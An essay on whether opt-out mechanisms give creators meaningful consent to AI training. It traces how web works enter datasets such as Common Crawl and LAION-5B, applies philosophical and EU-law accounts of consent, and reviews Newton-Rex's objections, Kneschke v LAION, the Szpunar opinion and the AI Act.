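# Do Training-Data Opt-Outs Give Creators Meaningful Consent?

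## How published work becomes training data

Generative AI models such as Claude, Stable Diffusion and the ones behind ChatGPT get their abilities from training. A developer runs a program over an enormous collection of text, images or other media, and the program adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model can predict that material well. Much of the material comes from the public web, where people posted it for others to read or view. Some of them object to this use, and they can now refuse it or set terms through rules in a website's files, registries, tools that alter images, and licences.

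Most of these are opt-outs. Under an opt-out rule, a developer may use a work unless someone objects, whereas an opt-in rule requires someone's agreement first. How much an objection achieves depends on when in the process it is made and who can make it.

Three parties can have a say over a published work. The creator is the person who made it. The rightsholder owns the copyright, and is often a publisher, a record label or the creator's employer. The site operator controls the server and domain from which a program can fetch the work. For example, a freelance illustrator who posts a painting on a personal portfolio site and a social platform is the creator and the rightsholder, and operates the portfolio site but not the platform. A staff reporter who writes an article for a newspaper's website is only the creator, because the newspaper owns the copyright and runs the site.

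### From a web page to an archive

Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that a browser first loads a web page's HTML, the file that holds the text, and then follows links in that file to fetch each picture from wherever it is stored. Spawning runs a registry of works whose owners object to training, so it has a stake in the wider argument, but these mechanics are standard. A program that saves only the HTML therefore gets the text of the bridge article, but for the lighthouse picture on the portfolio page it gets only a link and perhaps the alt text, a short description that site owners add for screen readers and search engines.

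Copies soon appear on sites that neither the newspaper nor the illustrator controls. An aggregator reprints the article under its own header, and a wallpaper site copies the lighthouse picture. The illustrator, however, willingly posted the picture on the social platform and accepted its terms. Host platforms license their users' posts to AI firms or train their own models on them, according to *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review. The platform already has the file, so nobody needs to collect the picture from the web.

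Elsewhere, the next step is crawling, in which a program called a crawler follows links across the web and fetches pages automatically and in bulk. Site operators can post a robots.txt file listing the paths they ask crawlers not to fetch. AI companies run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, to collect possible training material, but much of the web text used to train AI models came through the nonprofit Common Crawl.

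Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. It crawls the web about once a month and lets anyone download the result for free. Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August archive covered 40.2 million hosts and included 0.7 billion addresses that the crawler had never visited before. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models released from 2019 to 2023, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% had been trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

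Each archive comes in several formats. WARC files hold the complete server response, WET files hold the plain text, and WAT files hold metadata such as links. The bridge article is in the WET files, while the lighthouse appears in the WAT files as a link with a caption. Common Crawl describes WARC files as append-only and immutable once written, so deleting the article from the newspaper's site does not delete the archived copy.

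### From an archive to a dataset

Developers discard most of a raw web crawl, which consists largely of spam, boilerplate and repetition. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this process in detail for the Allen Institute for AI's open language model. The team started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, excessive symbols, internal repetition and languages other than English cut that to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass, which mainly cut long passages that recur across documents, left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these by topic and by an automatic quality score, and drew the final mix from about 3.15 billion of them, roughly one in eighty of the original documents. Common Crawl pages still supplied 76% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in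 that mix.

The Olmo team grouped nearly identical documents, including copies on different domains that differed only in their headers or footers, and kept only the copy with the latest crawl date from each group. If Common Crawl reached the aggregator's copy of the bridge article after the newspaper's, the aggregator's copy stays in the training set and the newspaper's is dropped. Anyone who later searches the dataset for the newspaper's domain will not find the article, though its text is there under the aggregator's domain.

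Old captures also remain in use. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a new dataset built from Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Removing exact copies reduced the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. If a newspaper began refusing crawlers in 2025, that would not have affected any capture in those snapshots.

Images took another route. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a dataset the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they searched Common Crawl's WAT files for image links with alt text and downloaded the pictures on about 300 small cloud machines. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers), to score how well each picture fitted its caption. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The team dropped English pairs that scored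 below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion pairs.

LAION published LAION-5B as a table of links, so anyone who wanted to train a model on the images had to download them from the servers that hosted them. The release of its smaller predecessor, described in *LAION-400M* (2021), included a tool for doing this. The lighthouse's row would give the image file's address, the caption, the width and height, the match score, and estimates of whether the picture has a watermark or is unsuitable for work. It would not give the illustrator's name or the page where the picture appeared. LAION-400M had a field for the type of Creative Commons licence, if there was one, but Schuhmann and colleagues list no such field for LAION-5B.

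The copy on the wallpaper site could have its own row. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B.

Creators have more chances to keep their work out of training when a dataset contains links rather than files. A dataset of files, such as Common Crawl's text, already contains the work, and the site operator can't change or remove copies that other people have downloaded. With a dataset of links, every new training project has to download the work from the original server. If the illustrator has taken the lighthouse picture down, the download fails. The server can also refuse the request or, as Spawning points out, return a different picture. The developer could in principle check for an objection before downloading, but Spawning argues that the downloading program usually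 goes straight to the image without checking robots.txt, which mattered only when somebody crawled the page, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. Once the developer has downloaded the pictures, it has a dataset of files, and later changes to the site don't affect them.

LAION replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs, after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in the original. Datasets of this type are still used. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, names the LAION family as the most common open source of image-text pairs for people who rebuild CLIP.

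### Who crawls and who trains

In both routes, one organisation fetched the pages, another sometimes assembled the dataset, and a different one could train on it. Commercial developers rely on the same division of labour. The developer of the language model Beam took 245 billion raw pages from outside providers and Common Crawl, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The largest companies publish less, but the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to post a summary of their training content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* notes that this duty has been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Common Crawl and other public datasets, commercially licensed datasets, private datasets from other third parties, pages that ClaudeBot collected, data from users, synthetic data, and "acquired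 physical texts". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also lists GPTBot and private datasets from third parties.

A newspaper that blocks ClaudeBot closes one of several routes into Claude's training data. Its articles may still arrive through Common Crawl, unless a robots.txt rule also covers that organization's crawler, CCBot, or through a data supplier whose crawler the newspaper doesn't know about. Printed books have no robots.txt file, so this kind of opt-out isn't available for them.

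### Training and grounding

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of texts such as the bridge article, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters whenever the prediction is inaccurate. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns to recover pictures such as the lighthouse from versions covered in random noise, using the caption as a guide. Each work slightly influences the final parameters, along with millions or billions of others. Models can sometimes closely reproduce a work from their training data. Deleting the article from the dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it.

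A finished product can also use the article through grounding. If a reader asks a chatbot why the bridge is closed, the product searches a web index or fetches the newspaper's page, then gives the text to the model along with the question, and the model uses it to write an answer. Grounding does not change the model's parameters. It depends on access at or near the time of the question, so a site operator can stop it fairly quickly by withdrawing access. OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt.

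The two uses have different consequences for the newspaper. Grounding may send it a reader, or may give that reader enough to skip the visit, and a newspaper could reasonably want to permit it while refusing training. OpenAI and Anthropic let site operators make that choice by giving their programs separate names:

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting possible training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
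| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetching a page because a user asked something | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

The separation of crawlers by purpose is incomplete. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates its requests, whereas Anthropic lets site operators block Claude-User. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single visit for both training and search.

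Google-Extended is a policy token that publishers can use to control how Google uses their content, which Google fetches with its existing crawlers. The token covers both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app, where Google supplies the model with content from the Search index when a user enters a prompt. A newspaper that uses the token therefore opts out of both uses at once. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*, it does not lose its place in ordinary search results by doing so.

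### Where a refusal can act

No one party controls the whole route. A site's operator decides what to ask of crawlers and which requests the server answers. The newspaper therefore has a say over its own copy of the article, and the illustrator has a say over the portfolio but not over copies on the platform or the wallpaper site. The rightsholder can grant or withhold a licence wherever the work appears. Being the creator gives someone control of the file only until it goes online, and even that is doubtful for the reporter, since the newspaper handles publication. Dataset builders and developers do the filtering and training themselves, and outsiders can object but cannot intervene.

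The mechanisms on offer fall into four kinds, and each acts at a different step.

- A preference signal, such as a rule in robots.txt, acts at crawling: the site operator states in machine-readable form which uses are unwelcome.
- A do-not-train registry acts when someone builds a dataset or downloads the files it links to: owners list their works or domains, and developers look them up and leave them out.
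- Cloaking acts at training: the illustrator makes small changes to the picture before posting it, meant to stop a model learning the style, while the related technique of poisoning aims to damage the model itself.
- A licence comes before any of these steps: a developer and whoever holds the necessary rights agree on terms, and the files can then go straight to the developer without a crawler.

Only the licence is opt-in, and a newspaper or social platform may sign it without separately asking the reporter or illustrator.

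## What would make consent meaningful

Suppose the illustrator never objects, and a developer trains a model on the lighthouse picture. Whether the illustrator consented depends on what counts as consent. Philosophers have defined it for medicine and political authority, and EU legislators have defined it for personal data. These definitions weren't written for AI training and need some care in applying, but they agree on many points.

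### Consent as authorisation

The political philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. Someone who lets a friend manage their money gives the friend a new right and takes on a duty not to interfere. To consent, a person must act intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily.

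*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) gives a similar definition for patients and research subjects. A person gives informed consent when they intentionally authorise a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. Going along with a plan is not enough, because a patient may submit to a doctor's orders without giving permission, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment.

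Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorising something from giving consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, Carol, who is nineteen, decides after long thought to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery. She authorised the operation, but her consent had no legal effect. Conversely, a patient who signs a form that means nothing to them can satisfy the rules without authorising anything. Opt-outs risk this second failure, because a developer can follow every rule of a scheme and still use the work of someone who never authorised it.

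Consent also differs from preference. Simmons treats consent as an act and approval as an attitude, according to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his 1976 article. People sometimes consent to things they dislike, perhaps because they are embarrassed to be the only one objecting. Someone who would have agreed if asked has not yet consented, so an illustrator who enjoys AI art and would gladly have handed over the lighthouse still hasn't given anyone permission.

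Payment is also separate from consent. A government could make developers pay every creator without letting any of them refuse, and many creators give permission without being paid. In the EU, a rightsholder can make a legally binding refusal through a rights reservation, a statement that removes a work from the general exception for text and data mining. If the rightsholder never makes one, the developer's permission comes from legislators, not the rightsholder.

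The remaining possibility is that not objecting counts as consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this for personal data in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to track entrants' browsing with cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, partly because no one can tell from an untouched box whether the user agreed, skipped the text or never noticed the box. EU data protection law now requires consent to be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action, and its recitals rule out silence and inactivity.

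The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery did not express consent to the cookies, because consent has to be specific. By the same reasoning, posting a picture for people to look at is not consent to training on it.

EU legislators treated opting out and consenting as different things. The original cookie rule gave users a "right to refuse". A 2009 amendment required their consent instead, and the court took this to mean that companies could no longer presume consent. This does not settle what copyright law requires, and the EU chose an opt-out rule there.

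Under Simmons's definition, people can consent only to the use of something they control. If the law lets anyone train on published work, the illustrator has no legal permission to give. The reporter whose newspaper owns the copyright has none to give even if the law requires permission. Both may still have a moral claim to be asked, but that claim needs an argument beyond the definition of consent, for example that the model will compete with them.

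### Five conditions

An opt-out leaves a creator one thing to do, which is to refuse. For that to be a real choice, five conditions have to hold:

1. The creator knows of the choice and roughly what it is about.
2. The creator can make it, by reasonably easy means.
3. Refusing does not cost the creator heavily.
4. Developers follow the refusal.
5. The creator can change their mind.

All three definitions require knowledge. Faden and Beauchamp point out that disclosure isn't necessary, because a physician can consent to a familiar procedure without anyone explaining it. Consent depends on what the person understands. A help page about a crawler discloses the choice, but an illustrator who has never seen the page still doesn't know the choice exists.

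A person's freedom to refuse depends partly on how easy refusing is and what it costs. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), consent is invalid if a person cannot refuse without detriment, such as substantial extra costs. One of the board's examples is a photo-editing app that won't work unless users agree to location tracking for advertising.

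None of the definitions lists honoring a refusal as a separate requirement, probably because the idea of permission already includes it. If a developer will train on a picture whatever the illustrator answers, the illustrator has no way to withhold permission.

The right to change one's mind has the weakest support. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The philosophical definitions contain no such requirement, and Carol's consent was genuine even though she cannot have her kidney back. For training, it seems reasonable that people who change their minds should at least be able to keep their work out of the next model.

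### Three test cases

How far an opt-out meets these conditions depends on who is using it, and three cases cover most of the range.

If opt-outs work for anyone, they should work for a news publisher. It runs its own domain, owns the copyright in its staff's articles, and employs people who can edit the site's files and read a crawler's documentation.

An illustrator who posts on a social platform owns the copyright, but the platform controls the server and sets the terms. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Rasin gives the example of an artist who opts out on a personal website while the same pictures stay available on Instagram.

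A photographer has opted out of AI training on their own site, but strangers have reposted one of the pictures on blogs, forums and wallpaper pages, often without credit. The photographer owns the copyright in every copy but controls only the one on their own site, and may not know the others exist.

### Whether silence can be consent

Someone who defends training on works whose owners never objected could argue as follows:

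1. Developers have offered creators a way to keep their work out of training.
2. Creators who stay silent know of the offer, or ought to.
3. They could have refused easily and without heavy loss.
4. Developers would have followed the refusal.
5. A person who stays silent in those circumstances consents.
6. So creators who stay silent consent to training.

Simmons would accept that silence can be consent, within limits. He imagines a Chairman Jones who announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one, which members must attend, will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. The members consent by saying nothing.

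For silence to count as consent, the members must know that Jones is asking for their consent. They need a reasonable period in which to object, and they must know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences. Silence would not count as consent if objectors had to cut off an arm at the elbow, or if they had to do a perfect back handspring, which is harmless but too difficult for most board members. It still counts if a member is merely nervous about speaking up.

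Simmons also thinks the members must stay silent deliberately. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, argues that this requirement is too strict. He adapts an example in which a party host announces that anyone who stays past ten agrees to a credit card charge for cleaning. One guest hears this, gets absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the guest has consented without ever deciding to stay, because staying freely is enough if they knew the condition or should have known it.

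Under Joseph Raz's 1986 definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, a failure to act can be consent only if the person believes that it will change what someone else is entitled or obliged to do. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends a looser notion, treating tacit consent as the absence of active dissent.

If Puryear is right, a publisher that read about GPTBot and never got round to editing its robots.txt file may have consented. But the party example depends heavily on the host's right to set terms for staying in their own house. A developer that trains on any work whose owner doesn't object is more like a guest who announces that they will borrow the furniture unless the host complains by ten. Chairman Jones's board members had also joined a body with a chairman and a customary way of objecting, while most creators have no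 such relationship with a developer. The illustrator does have one with the platform, so silence could mean more there if the platform asked clearly.

The factual premises hold in some cases but not others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer a way to refuse, but a data supplier with an unknown crawler does not. The offer also came a decade too late for pages that Common Crawl archived in 2013. Simmons requires that people know when the time for objecting ends, but developers rarely announce when a training run will begin, so creators do not know their deadline.

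A news publisher in 2026 has little excuse for not knowing about AI crawlers. Puryear discusses a case from Simmons's later work in which a diner doesn't realise that restaurants charge for food. If the ignorance is inexcusable, the diner still has to pay. But any adult can reasonably be expected to know that restaurants charge, whereas knowing the crawlers' names takes specialist knowledge and the list keeps changing, so an illustrator who doesn't know them isn't being careless.

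The publisher can refuse easily by editing one text file. The illustrator can use only the settings the platform provides, or leave and perhaps lose an audience. The photographer would have to find each copy and persuade a stranger to act.

The argument may therefore hold for the publisher, for articles on its own domain and developers that identify their crawlers. Even there, the evidence problem from *Planet49* remains, since an outsider who finds no AI rule in the file can't tell whether the publisher decided against one or overlooked it. The argument fails for the photographer's reposted copies, because the photographer did object but had no practical way to apply the objection to them.

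### Newton-Rex's case against opt-outs

In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), the composer Ed Newton-Rex makes the fullest case that these failures are inherent in opt-outs. He gives ten objections and concludes that no opt-out scheme, existing or hypothetical, could give rightsholders control.

His main objection is the photographer's problem. Opt-outs tied to a web address don't reach copies elsewhere, and labels inside a file are lost when platforms such as X strip them from uploaded images. Software that recognises works by their content would miss altered copies, a song inside someone else's recording, or a screenshot of an article. Smart glasses worsen the problem because they can capture a work that has neither a web address nor a label.

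Opting out also takes work. Newton-Rex has released music on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Spotify (through two distributors) and several other services, and sheet music through two publishers and elsewhere. He could not opt all of it out with a single decision, and each new piece would add more work.

Another difficulty is that companies usually introduce opt-outs after they have trained models, and Newton-Rex knows of no company that then retrained from scratch without the opted-out works. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI still offered it in November 2024. Even a later model may be trained on synthetic data, which is text or media produced by an earlier model that was trained on the opted-out works.

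His objection that publishers who refuse training also disappear from AI search now looks too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic give their search and training crawlers separate names, and Google-Extended doesn't affect ordinary search results.

An opt-in rule would not remove the problem of copies. A developer would still have to work out who owns a picture it finds on a wallpaper page, and the page's operator might offer a licence that it had no right to sell. But the rule would shift the uncertainty from the creator to the developer, which would have to leave out any picture whose owner it could not trace. An opt-out rule lets the developer use those pictures.

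Newton-Rex also argues that most people miss the chance to refuse. Stability AI trained its first Stable Audio models on tracks from AudioSparx, a music library. All of the library's artists could opt out, according to Stable Audio's *training data* page, but Newton-Rex reports that only 10% did. He compares this with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said that copyright holders must be asked before their works go into AI systems and 93% called for payment. He attributes the gap to people not realising they can opt out.

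The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different groups and the poll measured whether people want to be asked, not what they would answer. A musician can insist on being asked and then say yes. The 90% who stayed in at AudioSparx could include people who never saw the offer, were content with it, or disliked it but put off replying, and the figure doesn't show how many fell into each group. Surveying those who stayed in about whether they had seen the offer would help, as would a trial that gave some members an opt-out and others an opt-in.

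There is some evidence for each reading. Newton-Rex cites reporting that when the teaching platform Udemy gave its instructors a limited period to opt out, many heard of it only after it had closed. But he also notes that over two-fifths of the 100 leading English-language news sites were still not blocking any AI crawlers in February 2024. ChatGPT had been out for 15 months by then, and it is hard to believe that all of those publishers had failed to notice. Some probably wanted the exposure or hoped for a deal.

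He also cites a finding by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, that 85.2% of its customers who took any action on AI crawlers blocked them. That figure is weak evidence about the customers who did nothing. At least one musician disputes what happened at AudioSparx. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* reports that Anders Manga sued both companies in December 2025, alleging that they used his recordings without authorisation.

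Creators who don't opt out because they are indifferent have still not consented, since they haven't authorised anything. Defenders of opt-outs can reply that low take-up shows indifference, and some of it surely does, but this supports only the weaker claim that using the work of people who don't mind does them little wrong. To rely on that claim, a developer would need to know how many of the creators who haven't opted out don't mind, which take-up figures alone don't show.

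Silence under an opt-in rule would be just as ambiguous, since many willing creators would never get round to opting in. But wrongly including a work is harder to correct than wrongly leaving it out. A creator left out by mistake can join the next training run, whereas a developer is unlikely to retrain a model to remove a work included by mistake, and nobody can recall copies of the model that others have downloaded.

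### Opt-out as a workable default

A better defence of opt-outs is that asking everyone is impossible, not that silence is consent. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents left after filtering, and many web pages have no identifiable owner, while owners who can be identified may not reply. An opt-out lets training go ahead and gives those who care a way to leave. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AI companies and their supporters told the US Copyright Office that this might be the only effective approach. Rendle, a copyright lawyer, calls the opt-out approach "a sort of loss for both sides", because some developers want no duty to check for refusals, and rightsholders want control without having to ask for it.

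The Copyright Office sided with copyright owners in a pre-publication report of May 2025. It found that opt-outs conflict with the basic principle that using someone's intellectual property requires their consent. It accepted, however, that Congress could create an exception, in which case an opt-out would preserve some of the owners' rights.

Rules can be fair without requiring consent. EU data protection law lets companies process some personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, perhaps with a chance to opt out. In a shorter version of *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex himself accepts that opt-outs can make sense where silence does a person no harm, or sometimes where the person has had a clear chance to refuse. He mentions organ donation, pension contributions and marketing email. He thinks training meets neither condition, because it improves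 a product that competes with the creator and because developers have no natural point of contact with creators like the unsubscribe link in an email.

That last point is true of the open web, which is why the workability argument is strongest there. It does not hold for a platform or a library, which has an account for each member and can ask them at their next login. AudioSparx offered its artists an opt-out, so it could have asked each of them to opt in instead. That would have required few extra messages, though it would probably have produced a much smaller training set.

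## What legal force a refusal has

Suppose the newspaper adds a rule to its robots.txt file disallowing AI crawlers, and a developer copies the bridge article for training anyway. In the EU, that rule can make the copying unlawful. In the UK, a commercial developer generally needs a licence whether or not the newspaper has objected. In the US, the developer may ignore the rule if a court considers the training fair use. The newspaper uses the same file for all three places, and developers in any of them can fetch its pages.

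### The EU's exception for text and data mining

Copyright gives the rightsholder control over copying, and a developer has to copy a work to train on it. Exceptions to copyright allow some copying without permission. The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market created two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). It defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

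Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including commercial developers, mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the rightsholder has reserved the use. Under Article 4(3), a reservation must be express and made "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content publicly available online.

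The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* explains that a developer needs the rightsholder's authorisation to mine a work that has a valid reservation. For commercial developers, EU law is therefore opt-in for these works and opt-out for all others.

The staff reporter has no rights to reserve. The illustrator can reserve rights in the lighthouse picture, but can't use a robots.txt file to do so on the social platform.

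The photographer's position is less clear. Article 4(3) refers to works, not web addresses, so the photographer could argue that a reservation on their own site also covers the reposted copies. A developer could answer that its crawler found the picture on a wallpaper page with no machine-readable reservation. The main European cases so far concern the form of a reservation and leave this dispute open.

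A reservation also does not affect copies that a developer has already made lawfully. Article 4 lets the developer keep them for as long as they are needed for text and data mining.

### Kneschke v LAION

The courts in Hamburg have looked most closely at what form a reservation must take. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading his work while building LAION-5B. LAION needed the files to check the pictures against their captions. Kneschke had published through a platform whose terms of use reserved rights in ordinary prose.

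The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3, because it considered LAION a research organisation. That decided the case, but the court suggested that LAION would have failed under Article 4. The court thought the platform's terms could count as machine-readable because large language models can process ordinary text.

In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result but took a different view of the platform's terms. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by a European think tank, explains that the court required software to be able to interpret a reservation well enough to exclude the work automatically, not just capture its text. The terms did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether a broader prohibition covered it. Kneschke had not shown that programs could do this in 2021,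 according to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, a law firm's summary. The court concluded that LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as Article 3.

The court judged the terms by the technology available in 2021, when LAION made its copies and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about copying done in 2025, when language models could easily identify a ban on automated downloading as ruling out mining.

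Other courts have also disagreed about whether a plain-language reservation is enough. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled on a service that automatically reused publishers' news feeds (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). It held that a reservation for online content must be machine-readable, for example as metadata or tags, and that otherwise the exception remains available. A year later, a Danish court held that a prohibition in a website's public data policy could be enough. Neither case was about AI training.

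There is a reasonable case for each approach. A plain sentence is the easiest reservation for a creator to write, and a company that sells language models can hardly claim that software cannot read it. Reading one page of terms per site also seems manageable compared with the filtering developers already do.

Reliability is a harder problem. Terms may cover only some of a site's content, or contradict its robots.txt file. In *AI and copyright*, González Otero argues that if compliance depends on a language model's probabilistic reading, nobody can verify it and neither side gets legal certainty. She also accepts that a standard built around websites favours large companies over individual artists, whose work often circulates as separate files. A developer could avoid much of the uncertainty by excluding any site whose terms it finds unclear, though it would lose some usable material.

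Kneschke would have lost even with a perfectly written reservation, because both courts accepted the research exception. A rightsholder therefore can't use Article 4(3) to keep work out of a research dataset, even one that commercial developers later use. The refusal can still matter when those developers use the dataset. LAION-5B held only links, so a commercial developer had to copy the pictures itself and needed its own legal basis for doing so.

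The ruling also does not decide how the law applies to training itself. Hannes Snellman notes that the appeal court expressly limited its reasoning to preparatory steps. González Otero reports that the judgment is under review at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs several web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles and reproduced the articles in answers. A Budapest court put four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

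Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An advocate general independently proposes an answer, which the judges are free to reject. They have begun deliberating and will rule later.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. The Court's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his two reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use covered by the special right that EU law gives press publishers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company had confirmed it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

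The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) nevertheless discusses training at length, for completeness. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

His main conclusion is that the TDM exception generally permits training on protected works. If training fell outside the exception, consent would be opt-in, because developers would need a licence for every protected work and rightsholders would not have to reserve their rights.

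One argument for that alternative relies on the three-step test in international and EU copyright law. Under the test, an exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Critics can argue that a model trained on millions of articles or pictures, and able to compete with their creators, fails the last two steps. Szpunar examines each step and concludes that the test does not require a narrower reading of the exception.

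Szpunar would accept several kinds of reservation. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that he names robots.txt as a common method and expressly includes Google-Extended. Terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. That fits the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning but applies it to today's crawlers, so it could help rightsholders whose objections are written only in prose. They would still have to show what "reliably" means.

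Developers would also need lawful access to the works they train on. As Cornelißen describes this condition, they could not collect training data from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection. A wallpaper page with a reposted photograph is harder to classify, because it may contain no sign of illegality that a crawler could detect.

Szpunar points to the training-data summaries required by the AI Act as a way for rightsholders to check whether a developer followed a reservation. These summaries are of limited help to the illustrator, because larger developers have to list only the top 10% of the domains they crawled, and a small portfolio site may not be among them.

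The opinion also considers whether silence counts as permission, but only for grounding. Google argued that publishers who make articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected this argument. Publishing an article without a paywall is consistent with wanting people to visit the page and see its advertisements, which is how Like Company earns money.

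Rejecting implied consent does not let publishers block all grounded answers. Szpunar thinks a chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in an article. In his view, a provider may infringe the press publishers' right if its chatbot evades an effective technical barrier such as a paywall, or if an answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's economics. He counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the central premise. His objection also applies to rights reservations. In principle, a publisher that reserves its rights can make a developer negotiate for a licence, but one with little bargaining power may only be able to choose between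 free use and no use.

The Court often follows its advocates general. If it does so here, it will decline to answer the training questions, and Szpunar's views on reservations will remain persuasive but not binding. National courts would then have to keep interpreting Article 4(3) themselves or refer a case to the Court in which the developer did train on the claimant's works.

### The AI Act and the list of protocols

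A rightsholder who relies on Article 4(3) has to sue in a national court and prove that someone copied the work. The AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can enforce. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must enable the provider to identify and follow reservations, including through state-of-the-art technologies.

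The act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, state that this duty applies wherever the training took place. A developer in California that wants European customers therefore has a reason to respect European reservations even if American law would let it ignore them.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the duty and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The newspaper would not receive that money. It could complain to the office, but to get compensation it would still have to sue under copyright law.

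A voluntary code of practice gives developers more specific instructions. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit under Measure 1.3 to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, and to follow later versions of that protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force if those versions prove workable. The standards body's group on AI preferences is still working on a shared vocabulary. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Office also supervises providers that have not signed.

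The robots.txt commitment concerns the signatories' crawlers. It gives much less guidance on pages that reach a developer in someone else's dataset, although the broader duty in Article 53 still applies to the developer's copyright policy.

Measure 1.3 also covers other machine-readable protocols. Some qualify because a European or international standards organisation has adopted them, and others can qualify through an EU process that seeks general agreement among developers and rightsholders. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, argues that legislators kept Article 4 broad so that markets and experts could develop the technical solutions.

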